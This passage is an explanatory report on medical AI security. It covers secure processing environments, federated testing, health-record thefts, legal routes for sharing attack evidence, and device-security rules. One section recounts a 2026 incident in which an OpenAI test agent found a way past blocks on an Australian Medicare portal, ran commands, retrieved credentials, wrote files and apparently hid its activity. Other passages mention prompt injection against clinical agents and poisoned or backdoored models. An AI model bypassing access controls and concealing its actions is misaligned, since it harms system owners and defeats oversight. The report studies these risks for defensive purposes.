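A secure processing environment gives one team controlled access to patient records. The records go into a protected computing space where approved users analyse them, and staff or software check what the users want to take out. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, makes this the normal route for research on health records. Under the regulation as adopted, a company or researcher applies to a national body for a permit that states the purpose. The user receives anonymised records or, if the purpose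 requires it, pseudonymised ones, and may download only results that contain no personal data. Patients can opt out.

The rules on research use are due to apply to most kinds of data from March 2029 and to some others, including genetic data, from March 2031. So there is little direct evidence yet of how well the system will work across Europe. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* reports that the Health Data Space is also testing a federated design, so both approaches may end up in use.

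The download rule is easy to apply to a table of averages but hard to apply to a trained model, because a model's weights can contain traces of individual records. Differential privacy for each patient would give whoever decides whether the file is anonymous a stated limit on how much one patient's data can affect the model, while passing a membership test would show only that one attack had failed.

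Hospitals can also keep their records in place and run calculations that outsiders send. DataSHIELD, a long-established system of this kind, returns only aggregate results to analysts, who cannot change the disclosure limits the hospital sets. This works well for statistics but does not produce a complex image model.

Testing a finished model at many hospitals exposes less than training one. The developer sends the model to each hospital, which runs it on its own patients and returns only the scores. FLIP runs these tests as a separate type of job in which hospitals return no updates, so a dishonest hospital cannot alter the model. MedPerf, another platform, has run such tests at nine hospitals. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* explains that such tests are needed because tumour models often do worse at hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from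 those in the training data.

The tests also have weaknesses. A hospital can report false scores, and a score based on two or three patients may reveal something about them. Ordinary test images would not reveal a backdoor. The developer cannot look at the images when a result seems odd. Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe a preparation step that once fed X-rays to a model sideways, which lowered every score without producing an error message. Each hospital also receives a copy of the model, and anyone there could use it to plan an evasion attack or to test whether a particular patient's data was used in training.

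| Arrangement | What leaves the hospital | Who could learn about patients from it | Who can inspect the records for poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled records | All the records | Whoever holds the pool, or breaks into it | One team, across all hospitals |
| Federated learning | An update in every round | Whoever runs the server or stores the updates | Each hospital, for its own records |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | A masked update in every round | Hospitals that collude, or anyone who can learn from the total | Each hospital, for its own records |
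| Secure processing environment | Records, into a controlled space | The operator and the approved users | Approved staff, across all the hospitals in the permit |
| Testing only | Scores | The developer, if the groups are very small | Each hospital, for its own test cases |

For a few hospitals that trust each other but cannot legally move records, federated learning with noise added to protect each patient is a reasonable choice, although the noise will reduce accuracy most where there are few patients. A large group whose members barely know each other has more reason to worry about poisoning, and a secure processing environment would let one team search all the records for poisoned data. That team would have to be trustworthy, and a single break-in could expose every hospital's patients.

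## Incidents and security findings in services now in use

As of the end of 2026, nobody seems to have published a confirmed case of an evasion or poisoning attack on a clinical model outside laboratories and research projects. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues also knew of no sophisticated attack of this kind in March 2019. The closest cases are tests, such as Mirsky and colleagues' alteration of CT scans on a hospital's own network and the red-team attack on Doctronic, a prescription-renewal service. However, ordinary thieves have stolen millions of records from health services, and in June 2026 an AI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

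### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

For a case to become public, somebody would have to notice a wrong answer, suspect tampering, find proof and agree to publish it. Medical models make mistakes every day, so a missed pneumothorax rarely raises suspicion. To prove that somebody altered the X-ray, the hospital would need an untouched copy or a hash from the scanner. If the model was poisoned before it arrived, the hospital might find nothing wrong with its own files.

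If each attack on a medical AI service had a 1% chance of being publicly reported, the chance of no reports after 50 attacks would be about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). If the chance of a report were 50%, the chance of no reports after only five attacks would be about 3%. The true rate is unknown, but the lack of reports is decent evidence against frequent, obvious attacks and almost none against rare, subtle ones.

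No public register collects reports of attacks on medical AI. US law requires hospitals to report breaches of patient records, and the government publishes the larger ones, but an attack that changes a diagnosis may not expose any records. Regulators also receive reports of faulty medical devices, but a report that a program missed a collapsed lung would not show that somebody had altered the image.

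### Stolen health records

Ordinary theft of health records is much better documented. In 2022, criminals broke into the network of Medibank Private, an Australian health insurer, and took 9.7 million records. According to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyber attack*, the records included names, dates of birth, Medicare numbers and sensitive medical information, and some later appeared on the dark web. Wong, in *Australia warned to wise up as cyber attacks continue*, reports a larger theft from MediSecure, an electronic prescription provider that lost the data of 12.9 million customers, equal to almost half of Australia's population.

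A thief who has records like these can learn who is ill without querying a model. The stolen data could also help someone attack a model, by supplying the partial records that the membership-inference audits assumed an attacker already had.

In Help Net Security's *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven says that ransomware gangs favour hospitals and banks because downtime costs these institutions so much. Unlike a bank, which can make its customers wait, a hospital can't lock a doctor out of a record in an emergency. Ward computers may therefore stay logged in for a whole shift, and many hospitals allow "break-glass" access, where staff open a record first and the hospital checks the reason afterwards. Busy clinicians are also good targets for phishing messages, which AI tools can now write in the victim's own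 language.

### Note-taking tools and unapproved agents

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have spread quickly. A briefing paper from the Australian Department of Health (2026) cites an estimate by the country's college of general practitioners that about 40% of GPs were using them in November 2025. These tools process whatever the patient says, including things a doctor might leave out of the written record.

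A note-taking tool can expose patient data without any attack. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario, Canada, that an Otter meeting agent joined through a recurring calendar invitation. The agent transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Encryption would not have helped, because the software sent the summary to everyone on an outdated list.

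Agents that can use other software create a larger risk. An agent with access to health records, billing and messages could remove information, change passwords or modify a doctor's orders. Security experts also told Bettelheim that an outsider could use prompt injection to take over an agent working under a doctor's supervision and make it search for sensitive records. Bettelheim gives no case of this happening to a hospital.

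The same article reports a survey of 250 officials responsible for health security and AI strategy. The survey was commissioned by Imprivata, which sells products that control access to computer systems and so has a commercial interest in the result. Of the officials, 72% said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Agents were in regular use at 28% of organisations, and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The 72% is the share of officials who knew of unapproved tools, not the share of tools that lacked approval. Those tools could include an ordinary chatbot used by a doctor as well as an agent that edits records.

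A tool that the IT department has never approved has probably not gone through a security test, but an approved tool may not have either. There seem to be no reliable figures on how many hospitals try evasion attacks, prompt injection or membership inference on their own systems.

### The break-in at the Medicare statistics portal

In the best-documented incident of 2026, OpenAI asked an internal model it was testing, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public products, to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that researchers use for aggregate figures. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the site had blocked the agent's requests and that the agent had found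 a way round the blocks.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that its model had run instructions on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. According to the company's fuller account, reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, read source code and technical information, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. Bettelheim, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, adds that the agent appeared to try to conceal its activity.

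OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* supports this independently of OpenAI, reporting that the portal does not hold individual data. In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its 28 September statement listed them among the items retrieved. Credentials can sometimes give access to other systems, although Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the main Medicare system had "not been in any way compromised".

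Marles described the agents' activity at three other government bodies as normal use of public information. But OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

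| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
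| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told |

Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice it and another four to report it. The company attributed the second delay to checking the facts.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said staff had thought of the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff. He told the committee the company would now notify organisations before it fully understood an incident. OpenAI had also begun monitoring models in real time during training tests and reported another break-in to the New South Wales government within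 48 hours.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon called the method "not super-sophisticated" but agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI could check its own records of what the agent did, and was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It had already notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched its own records and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. A hospital looking for altered scans would not have the attacker's records or a budget of that size.

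The committee sent its early advice to the prime minister on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies and an immediate review of the protections around government data. In November the government promised to create a regulator and to require reporting of cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, meaning AI actions that users did not intend. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that companies had until then decided for themselves whether to notify anyone. The planned duty falls on AI companies, so a hospital would not necessarily have to report that one of its models had been giving altered answers.

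In the Medicare case, an AI system attacked health administration, not a medical model. The attack changed no diagnosis and revealed no training records. However, an agent that can write files to a health server has the kind of access needed to poison any training data stored there. As far as anyone knows, the agent had no plan to harm Medicare, so looking for people with a motive would not have identified the threat.

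### What users worry about

In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied concerns that people raised unprompted, whereas surveys usually ask about risks the researchers have chosen. They collected about 5.8 million posts and comments, dated January 2020 to March 2026, from 14 medical communities on Reddit. A keyword search found 11,981 discussions of AI in health care, and a program trained on 1,400 hand-labelled examples identified 6,514 that raised concerns about security, privacy or trust. GPT-4o sorted these by theme, and the researchers checked a sample of 150 by hand.

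| Main theme | Share of the 6,514 posts |
|---|---|
| Trust and responsible AI, including safety and human oversight | 46.0% |
| How organisations use patient data | 16.0% |
| What data they collect | 14.0% |
| Regulation and legal compliance | 12.0% |
| Security vulnerabilities | 7.0% |
| How long they keep data | 5.0% |

Within these themes, human oversight came up in 31.6% of posts and clinical safety in about 29%. Together these exceed the 46% for their theme, probably because a post could have a second label. Nayan and colleagues conclude that worries about oversight and safety outweigh traditional privacy concerns, but that depends on how one groups the themes. The three about data make up 35% together, five times the share for security vulnerabilities.

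Many of users' specific worries match the incidents. One person described a clinician pasting notes from patient visits into ChatGPT, and another had refused to let a therapist's software record their conversations. Others discussed prompt injection and cited what is almost certainly the Korean thalidomide experiment, so laboratory results influence users' fears as well as research.

The sample is large, but it represents people who post in English-language medical forums, and the researchers could not confirm who was a patient and who was a doctor. The percentages are based on posts that already expressed some concern, so they do not measure how many people are worried. To see whether news events changed the discussion, Nayan and colleagues compared the eight weeks before and after each of 41 events. There was about one event every five weeks, so the periods overlap and it is hard to attribute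 a rise to any single event. The posts end before the Medicare break-in.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* cites an August poll by JWS Research in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The article does not give the sample size or method. The poll asked about AI in general and came before the government announced the break-in, so it cannot show how the incident affected trust in medical AI.

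### Studied attacks and actual incidents

Researchers have concentrated on attacks that change a model's input, corrupt its training data or extract data it has memorized. The documented incidents involved stolen databases, an outdated invitation list and a flaw in an old government website, and none required knowledge of how a medical model works.

Part of the difference comes from how incidents become public. Thieves reveal a theft when they publish the stolen records, 65 people were on the Ontario invitation, and OpenAI reported its own agent. Someone who altered scans to win insurance payments would try to keep the method secret, and each successful claim would look routine. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks on models occur, but they show which weaknesses hospitals already have.

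Laboratory studies usually give the attacker access to the scan, the training data or the model. In a hospital, an outsider would first have to obtain that access, and ordinary security can make this much harder. Many medical devices can't receive software fixes without new certification, so Preuveneers recommends putting them in separate network zones that allow only necessary connections. Vendors should get access for a limited time, with every session recorded. Monitoring software can learn which few machines each device normally communicates with and flag a new one. These measures would make it harder to intercept CT scans, as Mirsky and colleagues did, and easier to detect the attempt.

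These measures do little against a technician who is allowed to handle the scans or a referral letter that contains hidden instructions. Preuveneers also wants hospitals to limit what AI assistants that work on clinical notes can do, and to log whether a clinician or the model wrote each entry. An investigator could use this log to trace a false statement copied through years of notes back to the entry where it first appeared.

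## Sharing evidence of attacks without exposing patients

An attack that fools a vendor's model at one hospital will probably work at other hospitals that use it, and the quickest way to protect them is to warn them. Hospitals have exchanged warnings about ordinary malware for years. These mostly contain internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious programs, which reveal nothing about patients. But when the attack is an altered scan, the main evidence is a patient's medical record.

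### One altered scan and six ways to report it

Suppose a clinic sends a chest X-ray to a hospital, where a model gives a 97% probability of pneumothorax. The radiologist sees a normal lung. The clinic's X-ray machine recorded a hash of the image at capture, as Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed, and the hash doesn't match the file the hospital received. The clinic still has the original, so the hospital can compare the two versions pixel by pixel. The hospital wants to warn the vendor and the vendor's other customers.

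| What the hospital sends | What it reveals about the patient | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The altered scan | The whole image, and possibly the patient's identity | Reproduce the wrong answer and study the attack |
| A hash of the file | Nothing, unless the recipient already has the file | Recognise the identical file |
| The altered pattern alone | Usually little, but sometimes the outline of the body | Test whether the pattern fools the model on other scans |
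| A synthetic copy | Anything from nothing to a near copy of the scan | Reproduce the attack, if the copy preserves it |
| A model update | Up to the whole scan | Adjust the model, without learning how the attack worked |
| A written report | Little, if it leaves out unusual details | Check logs and scans for the same kind of tampering |

A hash of an attacked image can be shared safely because nobody can reconstruct the image from it. But changing one pixel by one brightness level produces a completely different hash, and an attacker normally calculates new noise for every scan. The same hash would therefore reappear only if somebody reused the file, for instance to support several insurance claims. Fingerprints that also match similar images would catch more attacks, but they could identify patients. Embeddings of brain scans, which work this way, identified the right patient in most searches.

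The difference between the original and attacked images looks like noise but can still contain traces of the patient. Suppose the attack moves every pixel up or down by two brightness levels. A completely black pixel can't become darker, so it stays the same where the attack would darken it. These unchanged pixels mark out the black background around the patient's body. When the attack targets a deep network, the noise also depends on the rest of the image, so a hospital would have to test how much anatomy someone could recover from it.

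Sending the vendor a model update may be no safer than sending the altered scan. The hospital would train the vendor's model on the scan with the correct label and send only the resulting changes, but an update from a single image can reveal every pixel, as the gradient inversion example showed.

Synthetic copies have the opposite problem, because an image generator would probably smooth away the faint noise the vendor needs. The hospital could instead apply the same attack to a public X-ray and check that the model gives the wrong answer again. It could send that image to anyone, because the image contains nothing from the hospital's patient. However, someone would have to work out how the attack was made, and few hospitals employ people who can.

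A sensible first step would be to send every customer a written report and the hash, then a demonstration on a public X-ray if the hospital can make one. The vendor may still need the original evidence.

US law often allows the hospital to send the scan to the company responsible for the AI tool. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces a provision that lets hospitals disclose patient information, without the patient's agreement, to the company responsible for an FDA-regulated product for purposes related to the product's quality, safety or effectiveness. If the product's label names several companies, the hospital may choose any of them, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The provision would not cover an AI tool that the FDA does not regulate, and it doesn't allow the hospital to send the scan to other hospitals.

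HHS says hospitals may not disclose patient information when they share cyber threat indicators, the technical details of an attack, unless another part of the Privacy Rule permits it. It reasons that such indicators generally don't include patient information, which is true of an internet address but not of an altered scan. The rule does allow a hospital to give police information that it believes in good faith to be evidence of a crime on its own premises. If the tampering happened at the clinic instead, the police might need a court order or another legal route.

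### Whether privacy law hides poisoning

Poisoning is harder to report because a hospital first has to find it. Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA and the GDPR discourage the checks across patients and hospitals that would expose it. In their example, the scripted-patient scenario, a hospital needs evidence of a plot before it may search for one. The text of the laws supports only part of this argument, and the GDPR supports it better than HIPAA does.

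HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records for "health care operations" without asking each patient. The US government's online code (eCFR, *§ 164.501 Definitions*) includes quality assessment, patient safety activities, auditing, and fraud and abuse detection among these operations. A hospital that checks whether its cancer model misses more tumours in one group of patients is assessing quality, so it can run the check without evidence of an attack.

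If the main purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge, the work counts as research, and the hospital then usually needs the patients' permission, a waiver from a review board, or data without identifiers. Abtahi and colleagues list review-board approval, de-identification and data-use agreements as conditions for using the data, but these apply mainly to research.

HIPAA also has a "data aggregation" rule that lets a contractor working for several hospitals combine their records for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations. Each hospital's contract must allow this, and the contractor can't simply pass one hospital's records to another. Twenty hospitals that use the same model could therefore hire one firm to look for unusual errors across their combined records.

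Hospitals can also share a limited data set, which leaves out names and most other direct identifiers but keeps dates and towns. In a poisoning investigation, those details help to trace a corrupted batch. Fully de-identified data would be easier to share, but it may lack them. Removing names from X-rays also does not make them anonymous.

The GDPR is less clear. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a program that flags records for a trained investigator would normally fall outside it. The investigator's review would have to be genuine, because the European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. Abtahi and colleagues say that Articles 6, 9 and 22 require explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or similarly significant effects, but explicit consent is only one of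 the exceptions to Article 22.

The other two articles are a bigger obstacle. Article 6 requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One such basis is legitimate interest, which can include network security according to the GDPR's introduction. But public authorities can't use that basis for their official tasks, and many European hospitals are public. Health data also need an exception under Article 9. The exceptions for managing health care, for the safety of care and medical devices, and for research mostly depend on EU or national law, so the same search could be lawful in one country and doubtful in another.

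Under a processor contract, a European hospital can hire a company to search its records on its instructions, but the contract does not create a legal basis if the hospital lacks one. If the company then used the records to improve its own product, it would usually need its own legal basis.

Abtahi and colleagues concede much of this and say that their reading is not legal advice. Their claim that most institutions avoid large searches anyway rests on a 2019 article by two law professors, not on a survey of hospitals. The claim is plausible, since a compliance officer can be blamed for an unlawful search but is rarely blamed for not searching.

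Some of the obstacles they list have little to do with privacy. In the scripted-patient scenario, a hospital that flagged "suspicious" patients could break anti-discrimination laws or fail its duty to provide emergency care, and changing privacy law would not solve that problem.

### Counting errors without sharing records

Hospitals can do some of these checks without moving any records. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same model to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and each has 200 confirmed cases a year. The model missed 10% of cases in the vendor's tests, so each hospital expects about 20 misses a year. After an update, a backdoor raises the rate to 13%, or about 26 misses per hospital. Chance alone typically changes a hospital's count by about 4, so a single hospital could mistake the increase for ordinary variation.

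Across all 50 hospitals, the model misses 1,300 of 10,000 cases instead of 1,000. Chance typically changes that total by only about 30, so the hospitals can be nearly certain that something has changed. Secure aggregation would let them compute the total without revealing any hospital's own count. They could also add noise for differential privacy. If they publish the total number of cases and the number missed, and count each patient only once, noise of about three patients in each total is enough for ε = 1. That noise would barely affect the comparison, whereas training a model with the same privacy budget often lowers its accuracy by several points.

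This simple form of federated anomaly detection has limits. A fraudster who altered ten scans a year would not noticeably change a total that varies by 30. The hospitals also need a confirmed diagnosis for each patient. A new type of scanner could raise the error rate as easily as an attack could, so someone, such as the contractor allowed under HIPAA, would have to examine records to find the cause.

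Abtahi and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the European Health Data Space, where national bodies would look for anomalies together. They expect this to give earlier warning than a central system, but they have not tested it. They also warn that three to five compromised countries out of 27 could poison a jointly trained model. They want the European Commission to include security requirements in the technical rules due by March 2027.

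### Matching lists and encrypted queries

Two hospitals might also want to know whether the same doctored file has reached them both. Private set intersection lets them find the entries two lists share without revealing the rest.

Suppose hospital A has files with fingerprints 4 and 9, and hospital B has files with fingerprints 9 and 13. Each hospital chooses a secret number, 3 for A and 5 for B. It raises each of its fingerprints to that power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. For example, 9³ is 729, which leaves a remainder of 16. The hospitals then exchange results, and each repeats the calculation on the other's values using its own secret number.

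| Fingerprint | Hospital | After its own secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 18 | 3 |
| 9 | A | 16 | 6 |
| 9 | B | 8 | 6 |
| 13 | B | 4 | 18 |

The order in which the two secrets are applied makes no difference, so identical fingerprints end up with the same value, here 6. The hospitals learn that they share one file but not what else is on each other's lists. With numbers this small, anyone could undo the calculation, so real systems use far larger ones.

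The method finds only exact matches, so it has the same weakness as the hash. It works better for internet addresses and malicious programs, which attackers often reuse. The method can't stop a participant from adding false entries. If the lists contained patients' names, a curious employee could add a neighbour's name and learn whether the other hospital had treated that neighbour.

An encrypted query lets a hospital look something up in a shared database without revealing what it is looking for. Suppose the database has three entries with the values 5, 8 and 2, and the hospital wants the second. It sends the numbers 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. The server multiplies each by the matching entry and adds the results:

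0 × 5 + 1 × 8 + 0 × 2 = 8

The server does all this on encrypted numbers, so its operator can't see the query or the answer. It must process every entry for each query, which is slow when the database is large. A small clinic could use such a query to check a file against a list of known attacks without revealing that it suspects an attack.

The mathematics behind these methods is well established, but evidence from health care is thin. In Computer Weekly's *The need for secure data sharing*, Ronen Cohen of Duality Technologies, which sells such tools, describes work funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. He writes that technology first used to study genetic susceptibility to COVID-19 later helped organisations share threat information, and that fraud and cyber detection models in financial institutions became up to 300% more effective. He doesn't explain what "effective" measured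 or who checked it. Even if the figure is right, banks can find missed cases more easily than hospitals, because customers complain when they notice a fraudulent payment, while a patient may not find out for years that a model missed their cancer.

Cohen also cites a 2023 prize competition, run by the US and British governments, in which teams used artificial data to work on financial crime and the spread of disease. The competition is better evidence that the methods can work, but it doesn't show that hospitals could use them to find poisoned records. No one seems to have published a pilot in which several hospitals jointly detected an attack on a medical AI model.

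### Organisations that pass on warnings

The US health sector shares evidence of attacks mainly through Health-ISAC, a non-profit whose members include hospitals, insurers, and makers of drugs and devices. Members send each other malicious internet addresses, phishing messages, details of software flaws, and advice on responding to attacks. The standard formats for such alerts have fields for an address or a file hash, but a member would probably have to describe an attack that fooled an X-ray model mostly in free text. Health-ISAC can warn members about attacks on AI, but there seems to be no public count of the cases members have reported.

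The US Health Sector Coordinating Council brings companies and hospitals together to advise the government and write guidance, but it does not run an alert service. In November 2025, its cybersecurity group previewed AI guidance planned for 2026, with separate work on governance, medical devices, outside suppliers and security operations. The plans included playbooks for incidents such as model poisoning. Such a playbook could list what a hospital should save when it suspects an attack, including the original scan, the model's version and its output.

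MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on AI most directly. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains it as a public catalogue of attack methods, including evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, with case studies from research and real incidents. It gives defenders a common vocabulary, so that two hospitals can tell whether they are describing the same attack. In 2024, MITRE also started a scheme in which organisations report AI incidents and participants receive anonymised accounts. Removing everything that identifies a patient from an altered scan is harder than removing a company's name from one of these accounts.

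Europe has a health information-sharing group too, and a 2025 EU action plan gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the job of setting up a support centre for hospitals with an early-warning service. The EU relies more on compulsory reporting. Its NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors, including health care, to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. That duty covers the security of their networks and systems, so it might apply to an altered scan if somebody broke in to change it.

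### Legal protection for companies that share

In the United States, companies that share threat information rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* lists its protections, which cover legal liability, competition law, public-records requests and regulators' use of the shared information. The Act had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025, but Congress restored it that November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports another brief lapse in early 2026 and an extension that ends on 11 December.

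As of early December 2026, the Act is still in force, but only just. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add legal definitions for AI. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version by November. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader began the procedure for a government funding bill that might also carry the defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is also an obstacle because he wants changes to protect free speech.

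The lapses may already have reduced sharing. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Alger's (2026) *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, says that some organisations stopped their programmes entirely during the 2025 lapse. He names none, so it is hard to know how many did. Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January* reports that Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, welcomed the renewal that followed. The Act also supports Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats, which depends on it to help companies and agencies find and fix software flaws quickly.

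The Act may not cover every attack on a medical model. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them, so it should cover a report that an intruder changed scans on a hospital network. It less clearly covers a report that a clinic altered its own X-rays before submitting them, because nobody broke into a computer. The Act also requires companies to remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. In an altered scan, that information is hard to separate from the evidence of the attack.

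### Liability, trade secrets and competition

The Act protects a company from liability for sharing a warning, but not for the faults the warning reveals. If a vendor tells its customers that a faint pattern can hide a collapsed lung, an injured patient's lawyer could try to use that message to show when the vendor knew. A hospital that reports an altered scan may also have to explain how someone gained access to it. Abtahi and colleagues expect vendors to have strong reasons to conceal a poisoned model, and note that contracts and trade secrecy can prevent hospitals from examining one closely.

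Trade secrets also affect what a hospital can safely send. In a simple model with one weight per pixel, the pattern of pixel changes from a one-step attack reveals the sign of every weight the attack used. For a deep network, a single pattern reveals much less, but a large collection could help a competitor copy the model or an attacker fool it. The vendor would want to receive the evidence first and fix the model before others see the evidence. A hospital could agree to delay sharing it more widely, as security researchers often do with software flaws, if the vendor immediately warned customers in general terms.

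Competition law is a smaller obstacle. Rival vendors may need to compare attacks because the same attack may work on several of their models. The Act lets them exchange threat indicators without breaking US antitrust law, but it does not cover exchanges about prices, customers or plans for new products. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns, so a lapse in the Act would not make them illegal, though it would make lawyers more cautious. An organisation such as Health-ISAC can reduce the risk by collecting reports from each vendor and sending out only the technical details.

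A legal duty to report would make reporting depend less on companies' goodwill. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a US rule, likely to take effect in early 2027, that would require many companies in critical sectors, including health care, to report substantial cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours. Most small businesses would be exempt. An altered scan that a radiologist caught in time would probably not count as substantial. It might still be the most useful case to share, because the hospital would have the altered file, the original and the model's wrong answer.

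## Regulatory sandboxes and the security rules they test

Regulators can make companies show that a product resists attack before patients depend on it, whereas a vendor's warning reaches customers only after they have bought the model. Neither the United States nor the European Union yet explicitly requires makers of medical AI devices to attack their own models before selling them, though several rules and drafts come close. A regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, is one way to test whether such a requirement would work.

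### What the security rules demand

Since 2023, US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for handling security flaws, a list of the software components, and evidence of processes that keep the device reasonably secure. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them. Its guidance on how to comply, last reissued in February 2026, also recommends an analysis of likely threats, tests with malformed inputs, and penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to break in. The guidance is not binding, but few companies will ignore it, because the FDA also reviews their applications.

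Penetration testers look for ways into a device or a hospital's network, so they can miss an X-ray altered with faint adversarial noise, which arrives as a valid file from an authorised sender. The FDA addressed this gap in January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which names data poisoning, evasion, and model inversion (recovering information about the training data or the model) as threats. It recommends that companies explain in their applications how they control such threats and test the controls.

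As far as public records show, that draft is still not final. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put it on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency moved it up on 1 October 2026 to its main priorities for the following twelve months. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not legal duties.

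Devices built on generative AI are further behind. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess and monitor them. One idea is a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper is neither guidance nor policy and sets no expectations. The comment period closed on 19 October.

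Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These rules cover AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, which includes most diagnostic software. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, delayed the start for these devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would take medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements and leave the details to later device rules.

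Until then, European device makers must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires state-of-the-art software security but does not mention any of these attacks. The AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models. A clinical chatbot built on one of these models would benefit indirectly at best, because the tests look for large-scale dangers, not for errors such as bad advice about thalidomide.

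The HIPAA Security Rule requires US hospitals and their contractors to assess the risks to electronic patient records and protect the records against improper changes, so it covers an X-ray altered in the archive. It doesn't mention evasion or prompt injection, and it doesn't require penetration tests. In January 2025, the government proposed a stricter version that would require a penetration test every year and a scan for known flaws every six months. The proposal also explains that the rule covers patient data in AI training sets and models. Hospital associations objected to the cost, and the government doesn't seem to have issued a final version.

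| Rule | Binding on companies or hospitals? | Names attacks on AI models? | Testing it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device security law | Yes | No | None specified |
| FDA device security guidance, February 2026 | No | Not its subject | Penetration and malformed-input tests |
| FDA draft on AI devices, January 2025 | No | Yes | Tests of the controls against them |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From August 2028 for medical devices | Yes | None specified |
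| HIPAA Security Rule, current | Yes | No | Periodic evaluation |
| HIPAA Security Rule, proposed revision | No | No | Annual penetration test |

A company could hardly show compliance with Article 15 without attacking its own model, so the article may require more in practice than its wording states. Much depends on the technical standards and on what evidence the approving bodies ask for. If they accept a model because it withstands a one-step attack, a company could pass with the kind of defence that failed against adaptive attacks in 2018. A sandbox would let a regulator discover this problem before the rule takes effect.

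### What a sandbox could add

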